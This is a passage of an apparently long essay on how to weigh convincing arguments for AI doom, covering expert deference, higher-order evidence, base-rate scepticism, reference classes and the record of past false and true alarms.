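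Teachers usually recommend Critical Thinking, but Huemer thinks it is never the best of the three strategies in ordinary cases. If the experts agree, they are more likely to be right than a non-expert, because they are intelligent and well informed and have spent much longer on the question. If she thinks it through and reaches their answer, she has gained nothing, and if she reaches a different one, she is probably wrong. If the experts disagree, they have failed to settle the question despite their advantages, so she has little reason to trust her own answer. She should therefore defer to a consensus and suspend judgement where there is none. Huemer compares someone who does otherwise to a patient who diagnoses his own abdominal pain.

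He has a neat test for people who disagree. A student has completed a course in critical thinking and thoroughly studied whether moral claims can be true or false. He tells you that they can't. If you wouldn't adopt his view based on that report, you don't think his method is very reliable, so it is hard to see why he should rely on it himself. The same test applies to an intelligent friend who has spent a month reading about AI and tells you that humanity is doomed or perfectly safe.

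Huemer argues that if you combine the strategies by adding your own opinion to those of the experts, your opinion should have very little weight. If you counted it equally with those of a hundred experts, it would make up about 1% of the total, and people are tempted to give their own impressions much more weight than that.

Huemer acknowledges that his position has an awkward consequence. Most experts on reasoning recommend Critical Thinking, so a reader who defers to them should reject his conclusion. He answers that he is addressing the experts, who have to assess his argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them about it. This is a fair answer, but it means that his advice can't be for everyone, since, as Alexander also recognised, somebody has to think about the arguments.

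Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies that reasonable deference already involves critical thinking. You need some judgement to tell who the experts are and whether they agree. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and proposes that part of its value lies in forming a "critical identity". That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking in schools, but it is less helpful to someone who mainly wants to know whether AI will kill her.

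Huemer allows exceptions. You may have to think for yourself about a private decision that no expert has discussed, or about a public issue on which many experts have reasoned badly because of bias. Intelligence can make such bias worse, since clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. But to set the experts aside as biased, you also need grounds for thinking that you are less biased than they are.

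### Evidence about your own reasoning

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable your own reasoning is, rather than about the question itself. When Alexander found that several incompatible theories had all convinced him, he learned about his own reasoning, not about the Bronze Age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes other possible sources. If an equally well-informed and thoughtful person draws a different conclusion from the same evidence, you may have made a mistake. You may also have reason to worry if growing up in another community would have given you different religious beliefs.

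*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) contrasts evidence that you may have reasoned badly with an updated weather forecast. The new forecast may show that yesterday's confidence in sunshine was too high, but it doesn't suggest that you misread the old one. In a case of Christensen's that Fantl discusses, a woman solves a simple logic puzzle, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong nearly every time. She is immune, and her solution is correct. Christensen thinks her confidence should still drop dramatically because, as far as she can tell, there is only about a one in five chance that the drug left her reasoning intact.

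This is odd, because the facts of the puzzle entail her answer and the drug hasn't changed them. Normally you should be sure of whatever follows from facts you are sure of. Christensen accepts that she has to set aside good evidence, and that the most rational response to such news can violate some epistemic ideal. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Drugs, etc.* (2016), he considers *epistemic akrasia*, in which you hold a belief while thinking that it isn't the one you ought to hold. He finds that his preferred way of handling higher-order evidence makes akrasia appropriate more often than philosophers sometimes suppose, and that this might not be a bad thing.

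Some philosophers think that Christensen gives good reasoning too little credit. Roger White objects that the woman has competently deduced her answer, which ought to count for something. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, finds a deeper problem. Explaining why the woman should lose confidence takes two separate requirements, that her belief fit the evidence about the puzzle and that she have no evidence that her belief is flawed. Here they conflict, since she should believe her answer under the first and should not under the second. A third rule could decide between them, but she might then get evidence that she had misapplied that rule too.

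Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can remain rational even when you have strong evidence that it isn't. If she is right, the immune woman may keep believing her answer, and doubts about your reasoning don't necessarily make it irrational to believe what good reasoning supports. Skipper defends the older view against Lasonen-Aarnio in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*. Conee calls her case powerful in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, but criticises two further problems she raises.

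Lasonen-Aarnio's view is more attractive when you look at the woman from outside, because you can see that she is immune. But the 80% who are not immune also think they have reasoned correctly, as Ana did when she misread the evidence she shared with Anton. Lasonen-Aarnio may be right about which beliefs are rational, but Christensen is more helpful to someone deciding what to do after taking the drug.

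A compromise is to keep your confidence in the conclusion but become less sure that it is the right level of confidence. Philosophers call this level-splitting. In 2019, Steglich-Petersen proposed a version in which your opinion should also become less resilient, so that new evidence moves it more easily. You might be 50% sure that a coin will land heads because you have flipped it a thousand times, or because you know nothing about it. Three heads in a row should hardly change your estimate in the first case, but could change it noticeably in the second.

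Forster (2026), in *Conditionalization, Doxastic Resilience, and Higher-Order Defeat*, objects that if Bayes' rule already determines how you respond to new evidence, a separate requirement of lower resilience is redundant. Whether or not the proposal works as a general theory, it describes a sensible way to be unsure about AI. Someone could keep a low estimate of the risk, admit that he reached it by poor methods, and be ready to revise it quickly. Alexander's total refusal to change his mind rules this out.

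### When understanding feels complete

An argument can mislead you by giving you false reasons, but also by making you stop looking for objections. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, C. Thi Nguyen (2021) says that in daily life we treat the feeling of clarity that comes with understanding something as a signal that we have investigated enough. We need a signal like this because nobody can investigate forever. But a manipulator who makes a system of belief feel clearer than it should can get people to stop investigating too early.

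This may be why Alexander was so reluctant to look for rebuttals of *Ages in Chaos*. Even a sincere author who writes well can produce the same feeling. An essay that explains everything about AI in terms of a few principles could have this effect. So could Cegłowski's comparison with religion, which explains belief in AI doom so neatly that a listener may never examine the believers' premises.

The feeling of clarity is a reason to keep examining an argument for a while, but not a reason to reject it, because sound explanations feel clear too. Nguyen adds in a later paper that nobody can become invulnerable to manipulation. Our minds are limited and the world is vast, so we have to take shortcuts and trust other people. Epistemic learned helplessness is also a shortcut. "I can't judge this sort of thing" is a very clear thought, and someone satisfied by it may stop looking just as early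 as someone satisfied by the argument.

### Which of these defences apply to AI doom?

Moore and Fantl can help you dismiss the AI doom argument only if you already know, or have very good reason to believe, that its conclusion is false. People disagree about whether anyone does. Fantl thinks a feeling of obviousness can sometimes provide knowledge, perhaps because it draws on a lifetime of experience. This is plausible when a magician seems to produce a rabbit from nothing, since in decades of experience you have never known a rabbit to appear that way. AI doom also strikes many people as obviously absurd, but nobody has decades of experience with machines that could overpower humanity, so it is much less clear what their feeling is based on.

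Even if the risk is only 2%, many philosophers would deny that you know AI won't destroy us, just as they deny that you know your lottery ticket will lose, although a ticket's chance of winning is far below 2%. The claim that doom is not *probable* is easier to defend, and it is all you need to reject the AI doom argument as its proponents state it. You could be confident that doom is not probable and still think there was a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

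Fantl's point about amateurs is more useful, within limits. Most readers can't reliably judge forecasts about what a very capable AI system would want, so they shouldn't be surprised, or very impressed, when an essay containing such forecasts seems flawless. But Fantl also requires that they be competent to assess their own reasons for disagreeing. A reader who disagrees because he thinks LLMs will never become agents, or that society will adapt to AI as it did to electricity, is relying on another forecast about the same subject, which he is no better at judging. He would need a different kind of reason, such as a history of similar predictions that proved false.

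The other side can also use this defence. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could say that he knows it, that he expects clever people to produce reassuring arguments, and that he needn't be moved when he can't answer one. Fantl would say that he may remain unmoved only if he does know it, but whether he knows it is what he and the sceptics disagree about.

Huemer's advice doesn't depend on who already has knowledge. Prominent AI researchers take the danger seriously, while other experts think AI is a normal technology. By his advice, an ordinary reader should therefore suspend judgement, because there is no consensus to adopt. She could invoke his exception for biased experts, since people on both sides have money or reputations at stake. But she probably has a motive too, because most people would like the calmer view to be true.

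Doubts about your own reasoning have a similar effect. If you have good grounds to think you can't judge arguments about AI, you should give little weight to both a frightening essay and your own objections to it. Without archaeologists to defer to, Alexander would have had to admit he didn't know whether the orthodox chronology was correct.

Someone who distrusts his own judgement about AI can use Huemer's and Christensen's arguments to justify suspending judgement about whether doom will happen, but not to justify believing that it won't. The two attitudes are easy to confuse because both leave him unconvinced by the arguments for doom. If he had a low estimate before he read those arguments, he may be entitled to keep it, but only if he had good grounds for it in the first place. His inability to judge the arguments doesn't give him such grounds. Similarly, if engineers disagree about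 whether a bridge is safe and you can't follow their calculations, your failure to follow them is no reason to believe that the bridge will hold.

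## How does the stance differ from base-rate scepticism?

Many people think AI doom is unlikely because others have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. This is base-rate scepticism, which means giving a claim a low prior because claims of its kind have rarely come true. It is easy to confuse with epistemic learned helplessness because people use both to resist the AI doom argument. You can hold either view without the other, since base-rate scepticism lowers the probability you start from, while epistemic learned helplessness sets the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument close to 1, so that the argument hardly moves you from wherever you started.

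### Two sceptics

Suppose Ruth is a base-rate sceptic. She has looked at past predictions of catastrophe and gives AI doom a prior of 0.1%. She considers herself a good judge of arguments, so she gives a convincing one a likelihood ratio of 10. When she reads an essay on AI doom and can't fault it, her odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%.

Omar holds the stance, so when he reads the same essay and can't fault it either, he keeps his original estimate of 10%. He is still ten times as worried as Ruth, even though she changed her mind.

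| | A convincing argument has a ratio of 10 | A convincing argument has a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.1% | 1% (Ruth) | 0.1% |
| Prior of 10% | 53% | 10% (Omar) |

If Ruth read a second essay that was as strong as the first and independent of it, she would reach 9%, and a third such essay would take her to 50%. Omar would still be at 10%.

A prior of 10% isn't eccentric. The Effective Altruism Forum writer bgarfinkel thinks about 10% is a reasonable first reaction to the idea that any one of a number of risks could lead to existential disaster. He also observes that people who study such risks tend to worry most about the ones hardest to analyse. Omar may be stuck with his first reaction because he has stopped learning from arguments, including reassuring ones.

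*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* describes real people who resemble Omar. They are suspicious of every particular story about how AI could destroy humanity, including Yudkowsky's, but still think there is a few percent chance that it will happen somehow. The essay disputes their prior, the intuition that a disaster with a precedent implies at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude worse. The prior is the right target because their suspicion of the stories does not lower their estimate.

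The stance alone therefore never shows that a risk is small. Someone who has learned to distrust clever arguments and concludes that AI is safe must have got a low prior from somewhere else, and you can ask where.

### The AI messiah

Briggs (2022) gives a clear example of base-rate scepticism in *The AI messiah*, a post on the same forum. He imagines a man who tells you that God is coming, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that we will all die or worse if we aren't ready, but that if we are, we will have heaven on earth and our descendants might spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks that most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have the same form. Humanity has heard many such claims and all have been wrong so far, so he puts "very close to zero weight" on them.

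Briggs's evidence justifies a low prior, but it doesn't by itself justify giving a new argument no weight. Ruth has the same record in mind and still updates from 0.1% to 1%. To justify not updating, Briggs would also have to show that arguments for such claims have a likelihood ratio of 1. He comes close to this when he discusses testimony. He wouldn't update much on surveys of experts or elites within the community, because he thinks deferring to such people about past claims of this form would have misled you.

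A commenter called Thomas asked himself why he accepts the case for AI risk despite the low base rate. He attributed other people's resistance to epistemic learned helplessness, learned from hearing many convincing arguments of a similar form that proved wrong, or convincing arguments on both sides. He thinks this is often a good policy, but that taken too far it becomes modest epistemology, its critics' name for the view that you should rarely trust your own reasoning over the judgement of others.

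One of his examples is that a modest person would put the chance that they are asleep right now at one in three. Reaching that number requires both base-rate scepticism and an extreme version of the stance. The prior is one in three because people spend about a third of their lives asleep. Ruth would start from that prior too, but she would then notice that her surroundings are stable and that she can reread a page without the words changing, and conclude that she is awake. You stay at one in three only if you also give your present experience a likelihood ratio of 1.

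Thomas trusts the case for AI risk because he thinks the people working on it are better than average at reaching the truth. He says they think for longer and invite criticism. This is a claim about the likelihood ratio, so it answers the stance, but it answers Briggs only if the ratio is very large. Someone with a prior of 0.1% needs a ratio of about 1,000 to reach an even chance. Thomas sets a low standard when he says the community is clearly better than most people who have expected the end of the world.

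Briggs replied that Thomas had understood him well and that the point about epistemic learned helplessness was basically correct. He placed himself further towards the humble end than Thomas, so he seems to hold some of both views. He later wrote that he was as convinced as ever that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong, but that this was no reason for complacency.

### Alexander and the coffee argument

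In 2024 Alexander tried to understand a cruder argument similar to Briggs's. People kept telling him that because someone had once worried about something that didn't happen, AI wouldn't cause a disaster either. The latest example was coffee, which people once feared and now know to be safe. He thought this was like arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish. But intelligent people he respected kept making the argument, so he looked for a better interpretation.

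They might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they might mean that prophecies of doom always fail, but some prophecies of mass death have come true, and the people who warned of overpopulation and global cooling didn't predict that everyone would die. This reading also doesn't explain the coffee example.

Alexander then noticed that his own side makes similar arguments. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. The coffee story could be an existence proof of the same kind, showing that at least one alarm was false and so this one might be too. He rejects this argument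 because one case proves so little. If you doubt that you will win the lottery, hearing about someone who won won't make you less doubtful. An existence proof refutes only the few people who are absolutely certain.

Another possibility is that the coffee story triggers a heuristic by reminding you of other false alarms, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But you can list dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Alexander thinks you would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers before using the heuristic. He doubts anyone has done so, though he admits that insisting on such proof would eliminate at least 90% of discourse.

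This is the interpretation closest to base-rate scepticism, and his demand for a count is fair, but he asks for slightly the wrong count. Ruth needs to know what share of alarms were true, so her count should include warnings that were ignored and came true, but not dangers that nobody warned about.

Finally, Alexander considered whether coffee might be one piece of evidence among many. Any case for a Russian victory over Ukraine has to consist of facts like "Russia has good tanks", even though that fact doesn't prove Russia will win. As with Yudkowsky's coin flips, how much the fact should move you depends on how the speaker chose it. If he was looking for Russian advantages, he was almost certain to find at least one, so it should barely move you, but if he came across it by chance, it should move you slightly. The coffee story is weaker evidence, because you already knew there had been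 at least one false alarm. Even a fairly chosen example would add little to everything else we know about whether things are dangerous. Alexander concluded that he didn't know what these people were thinking.

The stance suggests an interpretation that he didn't consider. People once found the alarm about coffee persuasive, and you might have too, so finding an alarm about AI persuasive isn't enough reason to be moved by it. On this interpretation, it doesn't matter that coffee is nothing like AI, because the example is about how people respond to alarms. That would explain why the people he argued with move so freely between coffee, overpopulation and global cooling. *On AI Doom* quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay making the same point, that earlier generations also believed society was in decline, "and with just as much apparent reason". The essay accepts that if every generation had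 had a well-reasoned fear of armageddon, it would be rational to largely disregard ours. But it finds that only nuclear weapons had caused comparable fear among experts.

This is a better argument than the ones Alexander considered, but it doesn't justify the conclusion of the people he was arguing with. One false alarm shows that false alarms sometimes persuade people. The ratio is near 1 only if true alarms persuade people about as often as false ones do, and a list of false alarms can't show that. Coffee is also a poor example. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that the people blamed for the scare were kings, queens and alcohol sellers, not experts. The rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander thinks they were right, since organising in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Even with a perfect example, the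 argument would only justify ignoring the alarm. The people he describes also conclude that AI won't cause a disaster, which requires a low prior as well.

### Which past cases count?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which you take a base rate. AI doom belongs to many reference classes with very different base rates, and it is often unclear which class to use. This is the reference-class problem, and Ruth's 0.1% depends on which class she uses.

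She might choose religious prophecy. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares AI doomers with the people who set more than 200 failed dates for the apocalypse, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to turn such a record into a probability, gives 1/(n + 2) after n independent failures and no successes, or about 0.5% after 200 failures. But people who share a scripture don't make independent predictions. A commenter on Briggs's post asked how many independent messianic claims there had been, and could name only Christianity and Judaism with any confidence. If the 200 dates amount to three independent cases, the rule gives 20%. That is far too high for a prophecy, which shows how little you can learn from three cases.

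It is also hard to say what belongs in this class. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* groups predictions of an AI apocalypse with Christian ones but leaves out climate change, and concludes that effective altruists should prioritise climate change over AI alignment. Yet another of Briggs's commenters rewrote his parable to be about environmentalism, and it fits about as well as the AI version. In the rewritten parable, our greed is bringing a terrible disaster, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20, and if we change our ways we can live in harmony. We should take climate change seriously because of the physical evidence for it, not because it makes a different kind of story. To find out whether AI doom has good evidence too, Ruth would have to examine the arguments, which the base rate was supposed to save her from relying on.

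If she chooses new technologies instead, she has to decide what counts as going wrong. In a discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one participant complained that software fails constantly, even in fields with unusually rigorous testing such as aerospace, and that engineers can't easily apply many of those tests to machine learning. Another replied that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon notice if unhappy customers were leaving. Both could be right, because software fails often but rarely in ways that nobody can repair. The AI doom argument is about failures that nobody can repair, and much of the dispute is over whether AI would be an exception to their low base rate.

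A third possible reference class is the arrival of a more capable competitor. One of Briggs's critics imagines an Aztec ruler in 1519 whose scouts report strangers in giant boats. Some priests think a god may be returning, but the priests have always been wrong before, so he dismisses the report, and the invaders destroy his civilisation. Many other peoples suffered something similar, so this class has a much higher base rate than prophecy. It isn't obviously the right class either, since the Aztecs didn't build the Spaniards and couldn't study them for years before they landed. The critic doubted that such "base-rate tennis" could get anyone very far.

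A further problem, as *Memetic Judo #1* points out, is that a prediction of extinction can come true only once. Nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find only failed predictions, however dangerous the past was. Ruth can partly avoid this by counting lesser disasters, which leave survivors, but then she has changed her reference class again.

The choice of reference class matters more to her than the essay does. If she moves AI doom from a class with a base rate of 0.1% to one with a base rate of 10%, the same essay raises her estimate to 53% instead of 1%. Omar has this problem only if he took his 10% from a reference class. He might have taken it from a survey or a first impression, and his likelihood ratio is 1 wherever it came from. But he faces a similar problem when he decides whether his bad experience with other arguments applies to forecasts about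 AI.

People who know a lot about AI often reply to base rates by listing how AI differs from past cases. If the differences are important enough, the old record becomes irrelevant. Ruth can accept this reply if she finds it convincing. Someone who shares her prior but also holds the stance can't accept it, because it is another argument. He will stay at 0.1% even if the reply is correct.

### What would change their minds?

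You can change Ruth's mind with a good argument, or by persuading her that she has used the wrong reference class. You can also reassure her by finding a mistake in the essay, and if she agrees that it is one, she should return to about 0.1%. Omar doesn't trust himself to tell a real mistake from an imaginary one, so the refutation shouldn't affect him. To reassure him, you would have to show that he had no good reason to start at 10%.

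Omar can still respond to observations. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that a story is not evidence, because you can always find another with a different ending. Its example is *AI 2027*, which it describes as a science fiction story supplemented by predictive models that critics consider faulty. Someone who agrees could ignore every such scenario and still respond to a measurement or an experiment. Suppose researchers observe something that is five times as likely if AI doom is true as if it is false, and that Omar can confirm the observation without judging a long argument. His probability rises from 10% to 36%, while Ruth's rises from 1% to about 5%. But he may need an argument to justify the figure of five, because it depends on what the observation means.

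He would also have grounds to raise his ratio if he did well in a blind test on old AI forecasts. Ruth would learn from the same test whether her ratio of 10 is justified.

### Rejecting a particular premise

Someone can also reject the AI doom argument because he thinks a particular premise is false. For example, people discussing *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* disagree about whether ordinary training methods are likely to be enough to make AI safe. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. One participant objects that even if Anthropic's Claude were perfectly and permanently aligned, anyone who thinks so would still have to explain the more obvious failures of other companies' models.

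A person who rejects this premise doesn't need a base rate, and he can't be relying on the stance, because he trusts his own judgement about how training works. He would have to reconsider if RLHF stopped working on more capable systems, whereas Ruth and Omar never had an opinion about RLHF to revise.

A badly supported premise can still be true. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. If that is right, their book gives readers little reason to become more worried than they already were, but it could still be correct. Before telescopes, someone might have argued badly that the planets are other worlds. A listener who found the argument weak would have had no new reason to think that they aren't. He could reasonably have gone on doubting the claim, but only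 because he already thought it unlikely.

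## How often have clever arguments for extreme conclusions been wrong?

Alexander distrusts himself because of his experience with books like Velikovsky's, but people who dismiss AI doom more often appeal to everyone's experience, saying that experts have raised alarms before and the disasters never came. Two groups of researchers have tried to count how many such alarms were false. One concluded that every alarm on its list was false, while the other started with a list of supposed false alarms and concluded that hardly any of them were.

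### Twenty-six alarms, all scored as wrong

Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, describes a search for past situations that resembled the alarm over climate change. He and J. Scott Armstrong, both specialists in forecasting, collected 71 candidates from the literature and from experts. They kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of catastrophe from human damage to the physical environment, and people had called for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20.

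Armstrong, Green and Soon gave the full list to a US congressional committee in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (2011). It includes asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, second-hand smoke, and the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer. Most scientists would say those warnings were right.

Green and Armstrong scored the forecasts themselves, giving +1 if a forecast was accurate, 0 if the effect was minor or absent, and −1 if the forecast had the direction wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, liked the general method but disputed the scores for the two cases he knew well. One was radon, a radioactive gas that he had researched, which seeps into houses and probably causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. He points out that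 they gave radon −1, which would mean that breathing it saves lives. They also gave −1 to the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer, where he would have given 0 because the consensus is that it has no effect.

Three of the 26 alarms are versions of one argument, that population growth will lead to famine, so they aren't three independent failures. Malthus made the argument in 1798, Paul Ehrlich in 1968, and Donella Meadows and her colleagues in 1972. The 1972 book, *The Limits to Growth*, forecast a collapse in the twenty-first century, and in 2011 it was too early to call that forecast wrong.

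How Green and Armstrong gathered their cases may have contributed to their result. They asked experts for other situations involving "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm", but people tend to remember warnings that proved right as discoveries rather than alarms. Armstrong and colleagues called the findings preliminary and expected them to change as others scored the cases. Four years later, *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) still reported 26 alarms, all of them wrong.

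### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their chapter appears in the 2013 volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series about dangers that governments were slow to act on. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, mostly from four works that catalogue such scares, and compared each with later scientific reviews. They called a case a false positive only if regulators had acted and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't real. Adding up the verdicts in their table gives this result:

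| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another one | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four do not include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but no government restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner put the claim among the 11 cases in which no regulator acted. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone who wants to know how often frightening claims are true should count the vaccine claim as a false alarm.

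The 32 unsettled cases make an even larger difference. Of the other 32 cases, which Hansen and Tickner classed as real or false, 4 were false, or 12.5%. If all the unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or 56%.

Other researchers also dispute the verdicts. The count first appeared in a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had called risks real on weak grounds, such as an ambiguous statistical association or an assumption regulators had deliberately made too cautious. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort the cases differently but are confident that genuine false positives are rare.

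At least five alarms appear on both lists with opposite verdicts: acid rain, the ozone layer, radon, mercury in fish and second-hand smoke. The European Environment Agency also disagrees with Green and Armstrong about asbestos, since its 2001 volume dates the first credible warning to 1898.

Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, you couldn't work out from either list what share of alarms are false, which is the number a base-rate sceptic like Ruth needs for her prior. Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had already called false alarms, so they left out warnings that everybody accepts were right. Their figure measures how often those critics were correct. To find the base rate, someone would have to collect warnings without regard to how they turned out, such as every forecast of catastrophe in certain journals in 1970, and track what happened after each one.

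The track record also depends on what you think the alarmists claimed. The blogger algon33 argues that many alarmists we now laugh at were right about the effects. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at memorising long poems. Their mistake was to think that the harm would outweigh the benefits. That mistake is hardly possible with human extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy any benefits.

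### What critics could say at the time

The 1976 swine flu scare, one of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives, began with a reasonable argument. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new flu that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one of them died. The outbreak fitted experts' theories that major epidemics come every eleven years, that virulent strains return after sixty or seventy years, and that a new strain always leads to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine and a few died as a result of the programme.

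One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested producing the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. He could suggest this without refuting any of the theories. Other members thought distribution would take too long, and they had a point, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use.

Ehrlich's critics had more evidence to draw on. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and food production grew faster than population. Ehrlich was right that the population was growing quickly and that farmland was limited, but his argument also assumed that farmers couldn't raise yields fast enough. By 1968, Borlaug's new wheat was already giving India and Pakistan record harvests. An agronomist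 therefore had good reason to doubt the assumption, even without being able to prove that yields would keep rising. An ordinary reader might not have noticed it.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them any increase in the metals' inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and they would pay him any decrease. All five adjusted prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet tested a sweeping argument against something both men could observe, but it did not test predictions of famine. Simon was also lucky with the dates, since Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods in the twentieth century.

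Leo Szilard's argument for a nuclear chain reaction was right, but for years he had no evidence that it would work. Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, and he was right about the methods physicists then had, which used far more energy than they released. Szilard's idea required an element that gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. Nobody knew of one, though critics couldn't show that none existed. Szilard tested several candidates without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split.

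Someone who ignored Szilard's argument until 1938 would have lost little, provided he changed his mind quickly in early 1939, when experiments showed that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. Even then, according to Szilard, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

Critics wrongly thought they had refuted Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. A few years later, Knut Ångström reported that removing a third of the carbon dioxide from a tube hardly changed how much infrared radiation the gas absorbed. He inferred that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make little difference.

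Many experts accepted this objection for decades. It was wrong because the Earth loses heat to space from high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin and extra carbon dioxide still has an effect. A layperson who relied on the experts' refutation would have rejected a sound argument. Arrhenius was right about the mechanism, but his figure was probably too high, since current estimates centre on about 3°C. He was also wrong about how soon the warming would matter and whether it was a concern. He thought at first that people would take thousands of years to add so much carbon dioxide, and Armstrong and colleagues note that he expected the warming to be beneficial.

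### When people prevent the disaster

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs could explain why, though people now often cite "Y2K" as a false alarm. If a quiet New Year had a 95% chance given a serious problem that programmers had fixed, and a 100% chance given a problem that was never serious, then the likelihood ratio of the first explanation to the second is 0.95. The quiet New Year would then be almost no evidence either way.

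Systems that nobody repaired are better evidence. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy prepared much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old programs and benefited from software that others had fixed. Some unrepaired programs did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results because it miscalculated their ages.

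Unlike critics of Szilard and Arrhenius, critics of the Y2K warnings could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. Such tests confirmed that particular programs would fail, but they couldn't show how far the failures would spread from one organisation to another.

Green and Armstrong's list has the same weakness, because governments acted in 23 of the 26 cases. A forecast of harm shouldn't count as a failure if people prevented the harm by heeding it. Forecasts of severe damage to the ozone layer, for example, assumed that companies would go on producing CFCs, but in 1987 countries agreed to cut production.

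### Alarms about extinction

Early fears about trains and electricity were smaller than a forecast by leading experts that everyone will die, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that every new technology once seemed likely to end the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires, with good reason, after one killed a lineman in front of a crowd in 1889.

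In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Most people couldn't have refuted him, but physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it. A layperson can safely ignore an argument he can't answer when the relevant experts have answered it and agree, as they did here, but experts on AI have reached no such agreement about the arguments for doom.

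A closer parallel is Bertrand Russell's Cold War argument about nuclear weapons. He thought that humanity would destroy itself, return to barbarism or unite under a world government. Russell was a very capable philosopher, and good rebuttals from the time are hard to find. Yet someone who could not rebut him but expected things to continue much as before would have been right.

Nobody would have been left to record an extinction, but Russell also predicted that any survivors would live in barbarism or under a world government, and we have neither. He therefore overlooked at least one possibility, that rival states could keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them in a major war.

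We still can't tell from our survival how dangerous the period was. Near misses and smaller accidents are better evidence. Gelman says in his critique that he has long thought people can estimate small probabilities from such precursors. For AI, this would mean studying failures that people survive and asking how much worse they would have been with a more capable system.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

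Some critics think warnings about AI already have a track record. They say that safety advocates warned of catastrophe from earlier models, that companies released the models anyway, and that no catastrophe followed. To judge this charge, we have to distinguish predictions from calls for caution.

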